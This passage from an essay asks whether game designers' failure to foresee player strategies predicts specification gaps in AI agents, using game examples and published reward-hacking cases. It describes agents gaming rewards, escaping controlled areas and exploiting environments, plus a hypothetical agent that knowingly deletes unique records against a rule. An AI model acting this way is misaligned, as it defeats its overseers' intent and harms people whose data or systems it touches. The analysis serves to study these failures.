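# Does the unpredictability of open-world players predict specification gaps in autonomous AI agents?

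## The claim about open worlds and the question it raises

In an open-world video game, such as *Minecraft* or *The Legend of Zelda: Breath of the Wild*, the player chooses how and in what order to meet objectives. A linear game leads every player through the same levels in the same sequence. Some designers of open-world games say they can't predict what players will do in them. AI agents seem to work under similar conditions. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as files, a browser or a command line, and developers often let it choose how to reach that goal. The argument is that if game designers can't foresee what their players will do, developers won't foresee what their agents will do, and the instructions they write will have gaps.

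According to Eurogamer, the game designer Manveer Heir said that open worlds are among the hardest things in games to make, because designers can't predict how players will approach the situations in them. Heir was a gameplay designer on *Mass Effect 3* and *Mass Effect: Andromeda* at BioWare Montreal, a studio of the publisher Electronic Arts (EA). He made the claim in an October 2017 interview with the podcast of Waypoint, Vice's games site. Eurogamer wrote up the interview on 23 October, and a GameSpot forum thread titled *ex bioware man says poo poo thing about ea* reproduces the article.

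That "because" is the reporter's paraphrase, not a quotation from Heir. MCV's *EA are creating more open world games to encourage monetisation* quotes Heir from the same podcast calling open worlds "one of the most difficult things to make", but gives no reason for the difficulty. Other write-ups may not add independent support either. Game Informer's *Former BioWare Developer Says EA Is Moving Toward Open World, Microtransaction Focus* (2017), for example, credits its story to Waypoint by way of Eurogamer.

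### Andromeda is a poor test case

In the same interview, Heir gave other reasons for the game's troubles. The team started on a prequel called *Mass Effect Contact*, decided after some testing that a prequel was a mistake, moved to a sequel, and then restarted the design several times. By his account in Eurogamer's article, the released game probably reflects only the last two and a half years of direction. The studio also lacked experience with open-world work, which MCV quotes him as calling "the part we didn't know how to do".

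Inexperience and changing plans are alternative explanations to the unpredictability of players. A team that has never built an open world will probably predict its players badly, and so will a team that keeps changing what it is building. A designer on either team could feel that players are unpredictable, even if an experienced team with a stable plan could have predicted them fairly well.

Kotaku's *The Story Behind Mass Effect*, based on conversations with nearly a dozen people who worked on the game, adds more rival explanations. The original plan was for hundreds of algorithmically generated planets, but the leads cut the number to 30 and then to seven. The creative director changed partway through. The team had to use Frostbite, an engine that another EA studio had designed for shooters and that at first could not track a player's inventory. Most of the developers said the bulk of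 the game came together in under 18 months, though one disputed this. Mac Walters, the director who took over, said in PC Gamer's *Mass Effect* that the studio should have cut the scope further.

None of these causes involves a player taking an unforeseen route through a situation. The closest example in Kotaku's account is the character creator, which let players design their own hero and so made it harder for the animators to know what the hero's face would look like in any given scene. Player freedom did make a designer's work less predictable here, but the uncertainty was about the hero's face, not how players approached a challenge.

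Andromeda may not even belong to the genre. Before its release, the producer Michael Gamble said, "I definitely wouldn't call Andromeda an open-world game", and preferred the label "exploration-based". Sheridan reported the remark in *Mass Effect*, a news story for GamesRadar.

So the game's failure does little to support the claim. The claim can still be taken as a working designer's generalisation about the genre, and Heir is not the only designer to make it. Matt Firor, the director of *The Elder Scrolls Online*, says in Rock Paper Shotgun's *How the checklist conquered the open world, from Morrowind to Skyrim* that sometimes "you can't figure out what the players are going to figure out". He was describing one of the pleasures of the job rather than explaining a failure.

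There is also a structural reason to believe them. Hughes and Cairns (2021) interviewed eleven players for *Opening the World of Contextualised Player Experiences*. They point out that one player of *Breath of the Wild* can complete the main story and every side task while another goes straight from the tutorial to the final boss. They think it would be hard to find two players of an open-world game who had gone through exactly the same content. Ten objectives that can be completed in any order allow 10! = 3,628,800 sequences, compared with one if the order is fixed. If each objective also has three possible methods, the total rises to about 214 billion. No team can play through all of these, but it may not need to, since most of them may differ in ways nobody cares about.

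### What an agent shares with a player

The word "agent" is less clearly defined than "player". Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, survey the field and find no standard definition. They note that OpenAI describes agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic stresses that the language model directs its own process and tool use. Anthropic's emphasis is the useful one for a comparison with players, because a program that carries out a fixed list of steps has no more freedom than a player in a corridor.

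An agent's freedom has two parts, autonomy and agency, which can vary separately. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which a system's designers intend it to operate without the user's involvement. They set out five levels according to the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Agency depends on what the system can do. An agent that can only call a calculator, but runs all day with nobody watching, has high autonomy and little agency. An agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback has low autonomy and a lot of agency. In their view, developers decide the level of autonomy, and it doesn't follow automatically from how capable the model is.

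The agents that resemble open-world players are those with broad autonomy, meaning that they choose their own methods and people approve few of their steps in advance. Such agents are now quite ordinary. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August new sessions of its coding agent on several paid plans would stop asking the user to approve each action. An automated classifier reviews the actions instead and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment.

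Users had not been checking much anyway. They approved 97% of the permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, a research vendor replaced one prompt in each session with an obviously dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier stopped 89% of the same commands. These are Anthropic's figures for its own product, and testers may well be more careless with somebody else's code than with their own. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the whole plans Claude presents for approval. People seem to approve single steps with little scrutiny but object fairly often when they can see the strategy.

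A strategy is the way a player or agent pursues a goal. For example, an agent whose goal is to free some disk space might use the strategy of deleting the oldest files first.

### Two questions in one

What developers need to foresee depends on what they have written down. A specification is everything that defines acceptable success for an agent: the instructions, the rules, the scoring, and the limits built into its environment. A folder that the agent has no permission to open is part of the specification, just as a locked door is part of a game's. Testing means running the system before release and observing what happens. It requires a test oracle, which is the means of judging whether an observed behaviour is right or wrong. The oracle may be a script, a list of expected answers, or a person who reviews the result.

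A specification gap is a case where the specification permits or does not cover something its authors would reject. A strategy can be unforeseen without exposing such a gap. In chess, for example, nobody can predict the course of a game between two strong players, yet the rules correctly determine whether any move they could make is legal. A gap can also be foreseen, as when a developer knows about a loophole and ships the product without fixing it.

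This splits the opening inference into two questions. The first is about prediction, and asks whether the experience of open-world designers gives us reason to expect that autonomous agents will expose specification gaps. The second is about diagnosis, and asks whether the fault lies in the specification, the testing, or somewhere else when an agent does something nobody foresaw. Someone could accept everything Heir and Firor say about players and still hold that the rules for agents are mostly fine and that developers test too few cases before release.

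### Sorting a case

Three questions help with the diagnosis. They are a device made for this comparison, and no published framework stands behind them.

1. Would the specification have judged the strategy correctly, had someone shown it the strategy beforehand?
2. Had anyone tried the strategy, or the situation that brings it out, before release?
3. Did the agent know that the action was unwanted?

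If the specification would not have given the right verdict on a case, the problem is a specification gap. If it would have, but nobody had tried the case, the problem is a testing gap. If the agent could tell that an action was unwanted and took it anyway, the problem is a disposition failure.

Two of these need care. The first has to be judged against the specification as it stood, not by its authors' opinion. Authors who see a bad plan will nearly always reject it, so if their opinion counted, there would be no specification gaps. A catch-all rule such as "do nothing I would object to" raises the same problem. It rules out every bad strategy in principle, but whoever applies it, including the agent, can reach a verdict only with enough information to work out what the author would object to.

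In the third question, an agent "knows" that an action is unwanted if it had the relevant information and its output or behaviour shows it classing the action as unwanted, for instance in its working notes. This use of the word requires no view about whether software has beliefs or an inner life. Feng and colleagues similarly use "intention" to mean whatever prompts an action, so that it can apply to both people and machines. If an agent leaves no notes, investigators can put the same situation to it again and ask it to judge the action, but an answer given afterwards is weaker evidence about what happened the first time.

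### An agent with a full disk

In a hypothetical case, a small firm's server is 95% full, and the administrator tells an agent with command-line access to bring usage below 70%. Nobody approves the agent's steps, and a script scores the result only by measuring disk usage at the end. The agent finds and deletes 400 gigabytes of scanned customer records, which nobody has opened for three years and of which the firm has no other copy. Usage drops to 61%, and the script returns a pass.

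Suppose nothing told the agent that the copy was unique. The instruction doesn't mention records or backups, the agent's permissions cover the folder, and the script measures only free space. If someone had checked the plan against all three beforehand, it would have passed. The administrator would have been horrified by the plan, but nothing in the specification ruled it out. This is a specification gap. Nobody had tried this case, but a hundred more trials with the same script would all have passed. To find the problem, someone would have had to look at what was missing from the disk.

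Suppose the specification also forbids deleting any file that lacks a second copy, and a check compares every deleted file with the backup server and fails the run if one is missing. The deletion now violates the specification. Before release, the team tested the agent on twenty disks, all with working backups, and it did well every time. On the real server, the backups had stopped in March, but a status file still read "complete". The agent relied on the status file and deleted the records. One test with a broken backup would have revealed the problem, so this is a testing gap.

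In the third version, the rule and the check are still in place, and the team did run trials with broken backups, in which the agent stopped and asked for help. On the real server, the agent writes in its notes that no second copy exists and that the rule forbids the deletion. It deletes the records anyway, since nothing else will get usage under 70%. This is a disposition failure, because the rule covered the case and the team had tested for it.

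The amount of damage doesn't show which of these has happened. If the server had kept hourly snapshots, the administrator could have restored the folder in ten minutes, but the instruction in the first version would have been just as incomplete. According to *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), whether a human must approve an action depends on how the developers designed the agent's autonomy, while whether anyone can undo it is a property of the action itself. Anthropic similarly used separate scales for severity and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action when it had a model grade coding sessions that its safety systems had flagged. The severity scale ran from 0 for something like overwriting a scratch file, through 7 for deleting rows from a live database, to 10 for irreversible harm to a whole company. In all three versions, losing the records would score high for severity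 and low for explicit request.

Real incidents will often have more than one cause. If the agent in the first version, with its bare instruction and crude script, had also written in its notes that the firm would probably want to keep these records, the loss would have three causes: the specification didn't cover the case, nobody had tested it, and the agent went ahead despite having worked out that the deletion was unwelcome. A better rule might have prevented the loss, as might a trial run with a person inspecting the disk, or an agent that acted on its own notes. Kotaku came to a similar view of Andromeda's much-mocked animation, which the developers blamed on a combination of a small team, late technology and a change of software. A count of incidents by cause should therefore let a single incident appear under more than one heading.

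## What game designers fail to predict and what they can predict

Heir and Firor both say that players surprise designers. Designers could have predicted some of the surprising strategies with more time or attention, but others may have been impossible to predict without watching people play. Designers' experience supports a weaker conclusion about AI agents if the strategies they miss are mostly ones they could have predicted.

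### Emergence and progression

*The Open and the Closed* (Juul, 2002) divides games by how they present challenges. In a game of progression, such as an adventure game, the player meets separate challenges one after another and must perform a predefined set of actions to finish. In a game of emergence, such as a card, board or strategy game, a small number of rules combine to produce many possible games, and players design strategies for dealing with them. Juul suggests telling the two apart by searching for guides online, because progression games have walkthroughs that list every action, while emergence games have strategy guides with general tricks.

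Many computer games mix the two. Juul's main example is *EverQuest*, an online role-playing game, which he describes as an open world with built-in quests. Fighting monsters and gaining levels follow general rules, but the designer fixes the steps of a quest to bring a particular object to a particular character. So an open-world designer gives up control over only part of the game.

Juul then distinguishes three kinds of variation that rules can produce:

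- Rule interaction is a simple joint effect of two or more rules. In the shooter *Quake III*, for example, players fire a rocket into the ground and fly upwards on the blast.
- Combination is the variety of states and sessions that the rules allow. The 3,628,800 orders in which a player can complete ten objectives are a case of it.
- Emergent strategies are ways of playing that nobody can immediately deduce from the rules, such as the teamwork that the team shooter *Counter-Strike* requires.

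Only emergent strategies count as real emergence for Juul. He thinks rule interactions are too simple to deserve the name.

### Climbing walls with mines

Harvey Smith's best-known example of a rule interaction comes from *Deus Ex* (2000), a game that mixes shooting, stealth and role-playing, on which he was lead designer. In a 2001 talk, *The Future of Game Design*, he described how players used its proximity mines to climb walls. A mine stuck to a wall and was solid, so a player could stand on it. Players put up one mine, hopped onto it, put a second one a bit higher and stepped up again. Then they reached back for the first mine and placed it higher still. They could climb any wall in the game this way and leave the area the designers had laid out for them. Smith said that if the team had known beforehand, it might have capped the height.

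He treats this as undesirable emergence and contrasts it with desirable cases. In *Deus Ex*, the designers made one type of soldier explode when he died to discourage players from fighting him at close range. Players learned to lead him to a locked safe before killing him, so that the blast would open it and they could save their lockpicks. The team had not foreseen this either, but was delighted by it.

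Smith distinguishes strategies by what they do to the game, not by how hard they were to foresee. The mine trick probably exposed a specification gap, since the rules permitted something the designers would have preferred to rule out. The exploding soldiers did not expose one, although they surprised the team just as much.

Juul objects to calling the mine trick emergent, because it follows easily from the rules. He grants that failing to predict everything is a common, perhaps universal, experience in game design, but he thinks it is a poor basis for analysing a game. A critic would have to find out whether Smith or his colleague Warren Spector had understood the possibility at the time. That is a question about their biographies, and two games with identical rules could be classified differently. Juul says a designer may well fail to predict an emergent property, but that failure doesn't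 make the property emergent.

Smith's own definition supports Juul. Smith defines emergence as an event that nobody could simply have inferred from a system's rules. The example is a streetlamp that comes on when its sensor detects darkness. The light attracts crickets, their bodies eventually cover the sensor, and the lamp then stays on all day. The mine trick takes very little inference by comparison, because mines are solid and stick to walls, and players can hop onto solid things and pick mines up again.

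This weakens the argument from games to AI agents but doesn't refute it. The argument is about people who write rules, so a fact about designers is still relevant. If Juul is right, though, the mine trick shows only that one team missed something that a team with more time or a more suspicious tester might have caught. It doesn't show that open rules make such surprises unavoidable.

### When only simulation gives the answer

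Some consequences of simple rules cannot be worked out in advance. In *Weak Emergence* (1997), the philosopher Mark Bedau calls a large-scale property of a system weakly emergent if it follows from the system's basic rules and external conditions but can be derived only by simulation, which means applying the rules one step at a time and looking at the result. Finding such a property at step 1,000 requires computing the 999 steps before it, because no formula gives it directly.

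Bedau illustrates this with John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell comes to life if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive. A living cell survives if two or three neighbours are alive, and otherwise dies. Some patterns are easy to predict. A "glider" of five cells returns to its original shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal, so after 4,000 undisturbed steps it will have moved 1,000 cells. The R pentomino also starts with five cells, but it grows irregularly and throws off debris and gliders. Bedau says that, as far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether it grows forever is to let it run.

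Bedau's definition of weak emergence doesn't depend on what anyone knows or how clever they are. Even a perfect calculator would have to run the pattern, though it would do so faster than a person could. Weak emergence is therefore a property of the system, which is what Juul wanted in place of the designer's surprise. The mine trick isn't weakly emergent, because it can be derived by a short argument without running anything.

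Soler-Adillon, in *The Open, the Closed and the Emergent*, doubts that the line between predicting and simulating is so clear. In the Game of Life, the R pentomino takes 1,103 steps to settle, which is too many for anyone to anticipate. But the "modified beehive" settles after 16 steps, and an expert might foresee the result where a novice would have to run it. Bedau could reply that an expert who goes through 16 steps in her head is still simulating. For practical purposes Soler-Adillon seems right, since a more experienced designer can answer more questions without building anything.

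Unlike the Game of Life, a video game also has players. In Bedau's terms, their choices are external conditions, which the simulation needs as input. A studio could know what its rules would produce for every sequence of button presses and still not know which buttons people will press. Heir's claim was about predicting how players will approach a situation. For that, the studio needs real players, programs that stand in for them, or a good idea of what players want.

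### Why designers miss easy inferences

The mine trick was easy to infer, but nobody on the team did so, partly because there are so many possible inferences. A game with 20 mechanics has 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs of mechanics and 20 × 19 × 18 / 6 = 1,140 triples. With 40 mechanics, there are 780 pairs and 9,880 triples.

If a designer spends ten minutes thinking about each combination of 20 mechanics, the 190 pairs take about 32 hours and the 1,140 triples another 190 hours, or about five and a half working weeks in total. All 1,048,555 combinations of two or more mechanics would take about 20 years of working around the clock. A team can check all the pairs, and perhaps the triples, but not every combination.

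These figures are crude because most combinations do nothing interesting, while others matter only in a certain order or place, or when someone repeats them, as the wall-climbers did. The designer also has to ask the right question about each combination. Someone who considers the pair "player and mine" will think of the explosion first and may never wonder whether a player could use the mine as a step.

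Designers of such games also skip much of this checking on purpose. Smith recommends general rules partly because they save labour. In older games, programmers had to list everything that a weapon could affect. In the newer approach, a bullet carries properties such as heat or impact and affects any object that responds to them. A team with thousands of object types no longer has to write a rule for each pairing, but as a result nobody has thought about each pairing. Smith accepts that some of the resulting strategies will break the game and that guarding against them takes time and effort.

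*Breath of the Wild* took this approach much further. Its developers explained their method at the 2017 Game Developers Conference, and in Shacknews' *How Breath of the Wild Challenged Conventions in Zelda Games*, the director, Hidemaro Fujibayashi, calls it "multiplicative gameplay". Earlier *Zelda* games worked by addition, with each finished dungeon giving the player an item that let them do one more thing. In *Breath of the Wild* the player can climb, swim, cook, sneak and fight from early on, and each action can affect many kinds of object, which also affect one another.

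A "chemistry engine" handles many of these effects with three rules. Elements, such as fire, water, wind and electricity, can change the state of materials, such as wood, rock or the hero's body. Elements can also change each other, so water puts out fire. Materials can't change each other's state. To test the idea, the team built a two-dimensional prototype with a river, some trees and no puzzles. According to the games site Thumbsticks, Fujibayashi said the player's only challenge was to reach a simple goal. Players could cut down a tree and use the trunk to cross the water.

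Nintendo predicted quite a lot, though it didn't need to predict each solution. The technical director, Takuhiro Dohta, said the team had envisioned correct ways to solve every situation but didn't insist on them. The developers therefore knew that each challenge had at least one solution. They also had a fair idea of what people would want to try. Dohta said, for example, that anyone who sees a log floating down a river will naturally want to jump on it.

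### The stories developers tell

Other developers describe more complete surprises. In *Fallout* (1997), the player's first task is to find a water chip that the hero's underground home needs. turbo-wiki's *Speedrunning*, a summary of a video by the game's creator Tim Cain, reports that the team estimated 40 to 60 hours of play, though its own testers could finish the main story in just under eight hours. After release, one player finished in two hours, another run took 15 minutes, and a later one took eight minutes. The eight-minute runner skipped the water chip and went straight to the two enemy bases to destroy them, which was possible because the developers had forgotten to make the program check for the chip.

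Part of the gap between 40 hours and eight minutes comes from comparing a full playthrough with a race, and the testers had already shown how short the main story was. The missing check is better evidence of a failure to predict, but anyone who had searched the quest's logic for such omissions could have found it.

PC Gamer's *When bugs become features* describes similar cases. In the stealth game *Wildfire*, players can freeze a guard into a solid block of ice. The designer, Dan Hindes, assumed they would do this to living guards, but the program did not distinguish living guards from dead ones, and players could pick up and throw dead bodies. One player froze a corpse, threw a second one on top and froze that too, making a staircase to areas that Hindes hadn't meant anyone to reach.

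In *Caves of Qud*, a player can take over another creature's mind, then use that creature to take over the hero's original body. The program tracks only one takeover at a time, so when the second one ends, the player is permanently stuck in the creature. Some players have spent the rest of the game as goats or doors.

None of these examples needed simulation in Bedau's sense. Each is an interaction between rules or an omission in the program, and a few sentences can explain it. The examples are also a biased sample, so they show that designers miss things but not how often. Developers remember the strategies that amazed them, and journalists collect those stories rather than stories about players who did what the designer expected.

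*Emergent Puzzle Solutions*, by the game writer Emily Short, instead discusses why so few text-based games have solutions that their authors did not foresee. Short anticipated most of the action sequences in her own *Metamorphoses*, although players can resize objects, break them, pierce them, change what they are made of, and chain these actions together. This was partly because the game had few problems to solve. She thinks real surprises need attributes that most objects share, processes that change those attributes and work in combination, and enough puzzles that the author can't survey all the solutions. If she is right, freedom of action alone doesn't make a game unpredictable to its designer, and a small world with flexible tools may still hold few surprises.

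### What players reliably do

Players of open games also follow patterns. Juul says that they tend to respect the "game contract", meaning that they agree to pursue the game's goal. They therefore look for a good strategy, which makes some events very likely even though no rule requires them. Matches of *Counter-Strike* almost always lead to fights between the teams because the best way to win is to subdue the other side. Similarly, *Monopoly* ends in bankruptcy, and high-level players of *EverQuest* form groups for long sessions because defeating the strongest monsters requires it.

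In *Austin Game Conference 2003 Keynote Theory of Fun*, the designer Raph Koster (2003) claims that players who want to advance will always try to optimise what they are doing, and that if they see a better path than the "intended gameplay", they will take it.

Soren Johnson, who worked on the *Civilization* strategy games, argues that players will exploit any hole they can find, over and over, even when it spoils their enjoyment. His column "Water Finds a Crack" (Game Developer, *GD Column 17*, 2011) takes its title from the *Civilization* team's saying about this habit. In *Civilization 3*, cutting down a forest gave the nearest city ten units of production, and players could later replant the forest. The rules therefore rewarded planting and felling trees across a whole empire, which was extremely dull. In the role-playing game *Morrowind*, running raised a character's athletics skill,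 so many players spent hours running into walls.

His arithmetic for another *Civilization* strategy, "infinite city sleaze", shows how a designer could have seen the incentive in the rules. Each citizen works one tile of land, and each city works its home tile for free. With the same 100 citizens, fifty cities of two work 50 × 3 = 150 tiles, while five cities of 20 work only 5 × 21 = 105. Players who wanted to win therefore covered the map with tiny cities, although managing 100 of them was a nightmare.

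Yet Johnson also says that it is difficult to anticipate how players will optimise a game until thousands of them have played it and compared notes online. He can predict what players will try to achieve but often not the method they will use. If the same is true of AI agents, developers can expect them to pursue whatever counts as success, without knowing which shortcut they will find. Experience also helps. The *Civilization 4* team knew about the tiny cities strategy from earlier games and stopped it before release by charging maintenance for each city, at a rate that rose with the number of cities.

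The game contract is only a tendency, and some players set their own goals. Alexander Brazie's *Emergent Gameplay (Introductory Guide)* describes *Pokémon* players who catch only the first creature they meet in each area and treat any that faints as dead. These rules make the game harder, so a designer who assumes everyone wants the easiest win will predict these players badly. But a designer who knows their goal can make sense of much of what they do.

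### How well anyone can forecast play

Designers can also measure what players do. GMTK's *How Nintendo Solved Zelda's Open World Problem* retells a talk that Nintendo gave in Japan in 2017 about early tests of *Breath of the Wild*. The developers had placed tall towers around the map to draw players from one to the next. They plotted the testers' movements and found that about 80% followed the towers, while the other 20% wandered more or less at random. Many testers complained that the game led them along a line, and those who left the line found little of interest.

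The team then added many smaller attractions and used hills to hide most of them from view, so that walking towards one would reveal others. In later tests people chose their own routes, but almost all of them eventually reached the key locations. This account is second-hand and lacks sample sizes, but it suggests that designers can make the overall result fairly predictable while leaving the individual route open. The team achieved this by testing a guess, finding it wrong and changing the game world, rather than by forecasting correctly the first time.

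Researchers who build player models try to forecast what players will do. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey of the field, describes Maia, a line of chess programs that aim to predict the move a human will make rather than find the best one. A model that accounts for skill level captures what players at that level tend to do, while one that adapts to a person's past games can pick up individual habits. Chess suits this work because the rules define every legal move, so a player cannot choose an option that the model's designers left out.

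Researchers studying open play have to decide what to forecast. *Early Prediction of Future Behavioral Strategy from Process Traces* (2026) uses records of 11,080 people playing *PowerWash Simulator*, a game about cleaning buildings and gardens. The models use a player's behavior on two early levels, a back garden and a bungalow, to predict the same player's strategy on a later one, a fire station. "Strategy" here means the tendency to switch between areas of the level, which the researchers calculate from figures such as how often the player changes area or returns to one. A designer could forecast this tendency perfectly and still not foresee a trick like mine climbing.

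*Fig* (2026) tests whether a predictor that reads a game's mechanics can predict what players will do in games it hasn't seen. The players are AI models, so the result is not direct evidence about people. The researchers ran 5,310 episodes with five models and asked for the probability that a player would attempt a given behaviour at least once. They scored the answers with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the player attempted the behaviour and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25.

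The best predictor, a language model that saw 16 worked examples, scored 0.1965, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1496 to 0.2458. The top of that range is hardly better than always answering 50%. *Fig* calls the result preliminary. The researchers had also chosen the six behaviours in advance and written criteria for recognising them. Predicting whether a player will try a listed behaviour is easier than thinking of which behaviours to list, and when designers talk about surprises, they usually mean behaviours they hadn't thought of.

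### Removing a strategy or keeping it

In PC Gamer's cases, designers responded to unforeseen strategies in different ways. Hindes kept the ice staircases in *Wildfire* and supported them properly, although he says that including such things adds a lot of development time. In the space game *Deep Sixed*, players recorded the mating calls of prey animals and used them to distract predators. The developers feared this would make survival too easy, but left it in after seeing that many predators ignored the bait. The makers of *WizMUD*, a graphical chatroom, removed their windchimes after players found a way to grow objects so large that they crashed the server when they touched the chimes.

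Designers often judge a strategy by its effect on the rest of the game. Johnson asks whether it displaces every other way of playing or is a fun alternative, and whether it leads to an endless grind or gives a quick shortcut to players who need one. According to turbo-wiki, Cain will leave in a barrel that lets players jump a fence but will fix anything that makes the main story impossible to finish.

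Cain ran into such a case while making *Fallout*. A playtester walked into a room and shot a character named Gizmo before he could speak, which broke the main story. In GamesRadar+'s *Fallout creator Tim Cain reveals two playthroughs key to the RPG's history*, Cain says he then had the designers search the whole game for similar problems.

In PC Gamer's *The original Fallout's pacifist playthrough was an 'accidental' inclusion*, Cain recalls that another tester noticed it was possible to finish the game without killing anybody. This was an unplanned side effect of dialogue that mostly resolved quests without a death, and the team went on to support it. In Nintendo's *Ask the Developer Vol. 9, The Legend of Zelda*, the producer Eiji Aonuma says that players' reactions to *Breath of the Wild* were the reason the next game gave them the freedom to do anything.

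Studios can wait to see a strategy before they judge it, because a bad one usually does nothing worse than spoil a game. The firm with the full disk would have lost its customer records by the time it saw the strategy. Studios have less time to wait when a game has many players, because, as Brazie warns, exploits in competitive games ruin the experience for everyone else.

Players' reactions to losing a strategy can also surprise designers. Players of *Civilization* used to reload a saved game whenever they lost a battle, hoping for better luck. In *Civilization 3*, Johnson's team saved the random numbers along with the game, so the same battle would always end the same way. Some players were glad to be free of the temptation, but many resented losing an old trick, and a few decided the game was cheating. The team eventually made saving the random numbers an option at the start of each game.

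## The view that unforeseen strategies are specification gaps

The *Civilization 3* players who felled and replanted forests were doing what the rules rewarded, and most people would blame the rules rather than the players. On one view, AI agents that use unforeseen strategies are likewise following their specifications, and the specifications are wrong. AI researchers call this specification gaming, which means meeting the letter of a task while defeating its purpose. They also call it reward hacking when the agent exploits a score or reward.

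Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) argue for this view in *Specification gaming*. They write about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn more of a numerical reward. In one experiment, researchers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. Krakovna and colleagues blame the reward, because the learning method had found an easy way to get what the researchers said they wanted.

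A complete reward for this task would also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Few people would think to include these conditions. Better learning methods make such omissions more serious, because a strong method can find an intricate solution that a weaker one would miss.

Designers also leave gaps in the training environment. One simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, because the simulator's physics allowed it. Krakovna and colleagues think real systems can have a similar problem, even without simulator bugs. For example, the designers of a traffic management system might wrongly assume that the routing software has no security holes, perhaps because the possibility never occurred to them. Krakovna and colleagues therefore count the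 training environment, along with the reward, as part of the specification.

### Flawed scores and loose environments

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent collection of such cases. It has 26 anecdotes from the work of more than 100 researchers, and 16 of them are new first-hand accounts. The successes include Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played to the shock of expert players and which helped it win. The failures include a boat-racing agent that circled for points and NetHack agents that stayed on the early levels killing monsters.

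Dharna and colleagues sort reward hacking into two categories. In one, the score is flawed, so the agent earns a high reward by doing something its designers didn't want. In the other, the score may be reasonable, but the environment has a bug or lacks a constraint, and the agent gets around the challenge. Designers usually fix the first kind by changing what they reward and the second by changing the environment. The boundary is fuzzy, because the score and the environment define the task together.

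In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of battles in the strategy game *StarCraft II*, a separate agent controls each unit in a small army, and the agents have to learn to fight as a team. To help them learn, the designers rewarded them for every hit point or shield point that enemy units lost. But units of one race, the Protoss, slowly regenerate their shields. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the designers, says the agents learned to leave these units alive, let their shields recover and damage them again.

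Suppose an enemy has 100 hit points and 50 shield points. Killing it outright earns the agents 150 points. Stripping its shield and letting it recharge earns 50 points each round, so after four rounds the agents have 200 points and the enemy still has all its hit points. Anyone who considered the two rules together could have worked this out, as they could have worked out the mine trick in *Deus Ex*.

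In the other exploit, the agents learned to run out of the area in which the researchers' software controlled them. *StarCraft II*'s own computer player, which is quite good, then took over the units and fought the battle. Jakob Foerster, who worked on the same project, recalls that rewards were going up and the team thought training was on track until they looked at what the agents were doing. The team changed the boundary so that this could no longer happen.

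Other gaps would be much harder to find by reading the rules. In 2002, Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave, and scored each candidate on a signal sampled for two milliseconds. One high-scoring circuit turned out to be a radio receiver that amplified radio waves from nearby computers. Checking every pair of rules would not have revealed this, since no rule mentioned the computers.

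Like the stories that game developers tell, these anecdotes are a biased sample, so they can't show how often agents find such gaps.

### What patching achieves

It is unclear whether closing one gap led the *StarCraft* agents to the next. Dharna and colleagues write that the agents broke the simulator after the designers had patched the shield exploit. But Foerster places this battlefield exploit in the first experiments "without reward shaping", meaning without extra rewards for intermediate steps. The reward for damage was one such extra, so the battlefield exploit may have come before the patch or had nothing to do with it.

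If Foerster is right, removing the flawed part of the score would not have been enough to fix the problem, because the environment also had a gap. The agents farmed shields when they earned points for damage, but without those points they handed the battle to the built-in computer player.

A hide-and-seek experiment by Baker and colleagues (2020), described in the same collection, shows a clearer sequence. Two teams of agents played in a simulated space with movable boxes, ramps and walls. At first the space had no boundary, so the hiders grabbed a wall and kept running away behind it. The researchers enclosed the space and added a penalty for leaving it. For a while, play developed as they had hoped, with hiders building forts and seekers using ramps to get in. But the seekers later learned to stand on a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter, and the hiders learned to push ramps out through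 the corner of the play area.

The patch worked, in that nobody ran away forever again. It just had no bearing on the other bugs.

Some patches rule out more strategies than others. In another case, a team used reinforcement learning to control the plasma in a tokamak, a type of fusion reactor. The controller kept the plasma stable by using magnetic coils meant for another purpose, which put mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists asked the team never to do it again. The team retrained the controller without access to those coils, and it still succeeded. This ruled out every strategy that used the coils, including any that nobody had thought of, while a penalty for the one known misuse would have ruled out much less.

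A penalty can also work when designers know the full extent of the gap. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) built a five-by-five grid with four pieces of dirt and a bin. The agent could carry dirt to the bin or cover it with a rug, and it received a reward for each cell that didn't look dirty to a sensor. When trained on this reward alone, the agent covered two pieces and carried none to the bin.

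Osei then added a penalty of one for covering dirt and one for ending a run with dirt still in hand. These are the only ways to improve the sensor reading without cleaning, so the reading's total improvement equals the number of real deliveries plus the total penalty. After retraining, the agent covered nothing and delivered two of the four pieces. The final run still had a penalty of one, so the agent must have ended it holding a piece of dirt.

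The penalty was not enough on its own, even in a tiny world with a fully known gap. The repaired agent also learned from 20 demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new experience overwrote the demonstrations in memory, and the agent's real performance fell back towards that of the unrepaired one.

Dharna and colleagues conclude that retraining against each new exploit cannot reliably prevent the next one. Their cases show that one patch provides little information about what else is wrong. Determining whether patching would eventually close all the gaps would require a count of the new exploits found after each repair, which these anecdotes don't include.

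### The cost of leaving something out

The cases show that agents exploit omissions. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) offers a mathematical explanation of why a small omission can do so much damage. In the model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but the agent's reward includes only some of them. All the attributes draw on shared resources, so past some point the agent can increase one only by reducing another.

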